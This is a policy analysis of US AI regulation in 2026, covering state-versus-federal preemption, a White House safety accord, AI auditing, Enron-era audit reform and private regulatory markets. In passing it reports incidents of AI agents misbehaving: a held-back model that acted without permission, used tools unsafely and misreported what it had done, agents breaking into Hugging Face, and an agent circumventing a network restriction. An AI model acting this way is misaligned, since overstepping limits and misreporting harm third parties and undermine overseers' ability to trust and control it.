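In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes a broad ban on state AI laws unlikely after January. The administration can still use its task force and funding threats, since neither depends on a new statute. President Trump can also veto any bill that leaves state laws in place.

On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would replace the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause with "floor preemption", under which states could keep rules that are more protective than the federal ones. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. A floor would protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act where they are stricter than the federal law, but somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. For example, a state law with a 72-hour deadline and a narrow definition of an incident might be stricter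 than the federal law on timing but looser on what counts as an incident.

Democrats also took six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and gained full control of six more state governments. They won the attorney general offices in Iowa and Kansas, where they will inherit lawsuits against OpenAI that Republicans began. More states may now pass AI laws, and each new law would make preemption harder because Congress would be taking existing laws away from more voters.

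### Which government for which power

Businesses that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel in December that states already make conflicting demands, such as requiring companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do so. Schruers was particularly worried about small firms, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

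This complaint is reasonable about state AI laws in general, which number in the hundreds, but much weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Most duties under these two laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the laws share their main thresholds. A developer that must report the same incident in both states can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The trade association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 also adds little to the case against these two laws. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumes would follow if states stopped regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure has no independent support.

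A better argument for federal rules is that the risks cross state lines. An AI agent that escapes from a data centre in Texas can attack a hospital in Ohio, and voters in neither state have a say over a law made in Sacramento. Some Democrats agree. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level, and Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed the auditor laws, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

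But the choice so far has been between state rules and none. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI safety and tell the states to do nothing too. Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 for a similar reason, saying that federal rules would be best but that AI would advance before they were in place. States can be slow too. New York's RAISE Act takes effect 18 months after the legislature passed it in June 2025.

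States can also try different rules and let Congress copy the ones that work. From 2027 Congress will be able to compare California's 15-day deadline with New York's 72 hours, and see whether Illinois's audits find problems that company reports leave out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before lawmakers commit to heavier rules. The first year produced little evidence, because the biggest incident produced no report. California did learn that its definition was wrong, and that mistake does less harm in one state's law than in a national law that blocks the other states from trying their own. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said at the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and criticised a three-year preemption provision in a federal bill because it could stop states from responding to new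 risks.

Whether a state can regulate AI effectively depends on which power it uses. States are well placed to require disclosure. To enforce a disclosure law, an attorney general needs to find out whether what a company published matches what it did, and can learn much of this from witnesses and subpoenas. The company can't ignore the state's courts because it does business there. A state's disclosure law also informs people elsewhere, since anyone can read what the company publishes.

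States are much less able to control model weights. California can make a developer describe how it guards them, but cannot tell whether those precautions would stop Chinese intelligence, because the relevant evidence is classified. The state also has no spies and cannot issue export licences or pursue a stolen copy abroad. SB 53 partly reflects these limits by letting developers redact information for national security and by excluding risks from the federal government's lawful activities. A state could order a developer inside its borders to halt a training run, but the developer could move the work to another state.

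Nuclear power offers a precedent for dividing regulation between the federal government and the states. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act, which Cimino cites as an example of federal preemption, as leaving the states some power. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that radiation safety was a federal matter but let California block new reactors on economic grounds. A year later it allowed a jury to award damages under state law against a federally regulated plutonium plant. Congress could similarly reserve the security of model weights, classified testing and emergency orders for the federal government, set a minimum standard for disclosure, and let states require more and sue. A shared portal for incident reports would remove most of the duplication that companies complain about.

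## Company self-policing and private auditors under the White House accord

California requires large developers to publish safety plans, but nobody routinely checks whether the developers follow them. External auditors could do this, and Illinois will require such audits from 2027. On September 29, 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire auditors, although no federal law required it.

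### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long, plus signatures. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds run many frontier models, did not sign, nor did any foreign developer.

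Each company promised four layers of checks. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. Third, an external auditor or evaluator separately assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

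Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. The accord also does not specify who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. An auditor that found a serious fault might have no duty beyond telling the board.

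Even so, a public promise can have legal consequences. If a company told customers that its controls had passed an independent audit when they had failed, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue it for deception. Investors could also sue Anthropic, which is now a public company, if it misled them. But these laws mostly punish false statements, so a company that says very little about its audits takes little risk.

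The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met officials and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies made a weaker promise about their board committees, which they "will aim" to convene by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

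Under these deadlines, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. The auditor could spend that month helping to write them, but it would then be checking its own work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

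The Force has until about the beginning of February 2027, 120 days in all, to report to Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly includes the question of whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that the Force, at its first meeting, in October, asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study three subjects, including "model control and accountability". David Sacks, who co-chairs the council and so helps lead the study, has already taken a public position on its main question. When the companies signed the accord, he declared that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu's *Trump's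 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

It is unclear what the Force can do if a company breaks the accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found that nothing published by early October gave the Force a role in enforcement. Kupor has since said that officials will not just wait for companies to report that they have done the work. In an interview described in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance.

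Kupor wants to do this with existing laws, through the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* notes that legal experts expect this to be difficult, because lawmakers didn't write product-liability or anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. Under most hacking laws, for example, prosecutors must show that a person meant to break in. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. But the memorandum that created it is mainly about misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It focuses less on developers who lose control of their own agents.

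### The model OpenAI held back

The day before the accord, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks, but in tests it sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

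Nobody outside the company is known to have demanded this. OpenAI found the problem with its own tests before any customer could use the model, and it gave up a planned launch in a very competitive market. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), so the decision delayed OpenAI by a month or two.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers do not want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. This incentive to be careful is weaker when the harm falls on people who aren't customers, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times found, in a report that Basu cites, that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' systems.

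OpenAI also decides how safe a model must be for release. In early September it said that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it held back, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability on OpenAI's own scale. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI released it with extra protections. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders cannot properly compare it with the decision to hold back the later model without seeing the test results behind both.

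A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally, and that most of the recent incidents began in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a separate safety review before employees can use a model for practical work. An internal advisory group "may" examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI therefore already had versions of three of the accord's four layers and mainly lacked the external auditor.

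### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, did something close to an external audit of Anthropic. Anthropic gave it internal data so that it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

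This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors has less time to examine each one. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration, whether observed or only expected. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report understated the acceleration. On November 10 Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

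METR, an outsider with good access, reached a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic had published, and was able to say so. Nobody could have reached that conclusion from public information. It is harder to tell whether METR's work changed Anthropic's decision, since the company may have been about to reach the same conclusion.

The public, however, saw much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's summary without being able to check it. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence might help other developers speed up their research too. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic itself decided what to remove, and it was two weeks from selling shares to the public.

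METR has said it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free use of their models. This makes it more independent than an auditor who needs the fee, but it still depends on companies for access. Anthropic, for example, had no legal duty to grant METR access and could refuse next time.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance to show how audits differ. At the lowest level, the auditor has limited access and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the audit should be reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The accord does not mention levels, so two companies could both truthfully say they had passed an external audit even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent months examining training records.

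### How Enron's auditor failed

Financial auditors have faced similar pressures for much longer. American law has required listed companies to have outside audits since the 1930s, but before 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, and an auditor could earn more from advising a company than from checking its accounts.

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed dropping Enron because its accounting was so aggressive, but they kept it as a client and noted that the fees might reach $100 million a year. When an Andersen accounting expert, Carl Bass, kept objecting to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting it had overstated several years of profits.

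The big accounting firms were supposed to catch bad auditing by reviewing one another, but each knew that the firms it reviewed would later grade its own work. Deloitte gave Andersen a passing grade in a review that came out a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, must hire, pay and supervise the auditor. The act also created a supervisor for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can read their working papers, fine them and bar them from the business. The board inspects the largest firms every year. Listed companies provide most of its funding through a compulsory fee, and the SEC appoints its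 members.

Auditors still make many mistakes. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many of the riskier ones. The board has also had a scandal, in which KPMG hired people from the board and used leaked information about which audits it would inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

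But supervision seems to have helped. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

The accord's independent board committee comes from this system, but the accord has no supervisor, so nobody will read the AI auditors' working papers. In METR's case, a public inspector with access to the redacted evidence could have confirmed that it supported the conclusion, without publishing anything useful to a rival. The federal testing centre would be an obvious choice for this role, but it has too few staff for its current work.

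### Who pays, who can dismiss the auditor, and who is liable

An AI auditor may be under more financial pressure than Andersen was. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, although it mattered far more to the partners who worked on its audits. An auditor whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left.

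There is good experimental evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on a random selection of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Repeat checks would be harder for AI, because a model's behaviour is harder to measure than smoke. But the signatories could easily pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

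Under the accord, a company can also dismiss an auditor who finds too many problems, and it need not tell anyone. A listed company that changes its financial auditor must announce this within four business days and describe any serious disagreement with the auditor. The auditor then writes to the SEC to say whether the company's account is correct. A similar rule would place almost no burden on AI companies unless they had something to hide.

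Liability is harder to arrange. Suppose an auditor carelessly approves a developer's containment system, and an agent then escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the developer but might have no claim against the auditor, with whom it had no contract. New York's highest court took this view of accountants in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), holding that a careless auditor was not liable for negligence to a lender who had relied on its work. If courts did hold AI auditors fully liable, one accident could cost a small auditor more than it would ever earn, and few would take the work without insurance. A sensible compromise would be to make auditors liable up to a fixed limit and require them to carry insurance for that amount, which would give insurers a reason to find out which auditors were careless.

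### Private regulators with a government licence

A more ambitious approach is for the government to regulate private bodies that in turn regulate AI companies. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, develops this idea, which they first proposed in 2019.

The government would first set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. To get a licence to regulate, a private organisation would have to show that its methods could achieve those outcomes. Every AI company covered by the law would have to buy regulation from a licensed organisation of its choice. The private regulator would write the detailed rules, inspect its clients and penalise those that broke them. Officials would check the results and could withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

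Unlike the government, private regulators could pay the salaries AI researchers expect. They would also compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving the same outcome. Because they could change their technical rules without new legislation, they might keep up with AI better than a federal agency that takes 18 months to write a rule.

Private regulators might also compete by being lenient, and the only protection against this is for the government to measure outcomes. This could work for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but it is much less reliable for rare catastrophes. If a good regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, they have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If a bad regulator's clients have a 10% chance each year, they still have a 35% chance of getting through ten years without one. Officials would therefore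 have to judge regulators on something more common, such as how often their clients' agents get out of a test environment, and they would need reliable reports of these events.

The small number of AI developers is another difficulty. Six developers might support only two or three regulators, and officials would hesitate to close one if nobody else could take over its work. Andersen's collapse reduced the number of big accounting firms from five to four, and governments have worried ever since about losing another.

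Later proposals mostly make such regulation optional and reward developers who accept it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed protecting developers certified by a government-authorised private body from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The nonprofit Fathom has promoted a similar system of "independent verification organisations". Legal protection would give companies a strong reason to join. But it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful, and people harmed by a certified model could lose their claim to compensation, so the exchange is worthwhile only if the certificate is hard to get.

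Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a single body for the whole industry, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment by September. With a single body, a company could not look for a more lenient regulator. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Most stockbrokers who deal with the public have to join it, and the SEC must approve most of its rules. A body that AI developers could leave would have much less control over them.

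Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. They compare regulating AI with laws written for other industries to the shortcuts programmers take under deadline, which make every later change harder. Their agency would also cover competition and data protection, which a body for frontier developers would probably leave out.

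### The case for trusting the companies

Self-regulation has serious advantages. Developers know how they trained a model and can examine it at every stage, whereas an outside body has to learn this from them. Developers can also act far faster than a government. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. No agency could have obtained an order that quickly, although an agent can do considerable damage in two and a half hours.

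Companies also sometimes accept delays. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements, according to its *path to astra*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks.

Reputation gives companies another reason to behave well. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and the others copy it to avoid looking worse. In an example quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become interested in the practice themselves.

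thezvi thinks this works as far as it goes, but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. If the best practice in the industry is still inadequate, copying it does not make anyone safe. Reputation also depends on what outsiders can see. A company gets credit for announcing an audit, but under the accord nobody has to publish the result, so a thorough audit may earn no more credit than a superficial one.

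Amodei does not think promises are enough. In an essay on November 30, two months after he signed the accord, he called for laws requiring independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted by Ya Libnan. Sacks replied that this was "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules and small ones cannot. His objection is fair for rules that cover every AI developer, but Congress could exempt small companies, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold.

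American antitrust law also limits what the companies can agree to do. The signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, which the law generally allows. Agreements between competitors to produce less or launch products later carry much more legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development. OpenAI was able to hold back its own model, but Congress may need to act before a company can legally ask its rivals to hold back theirs.
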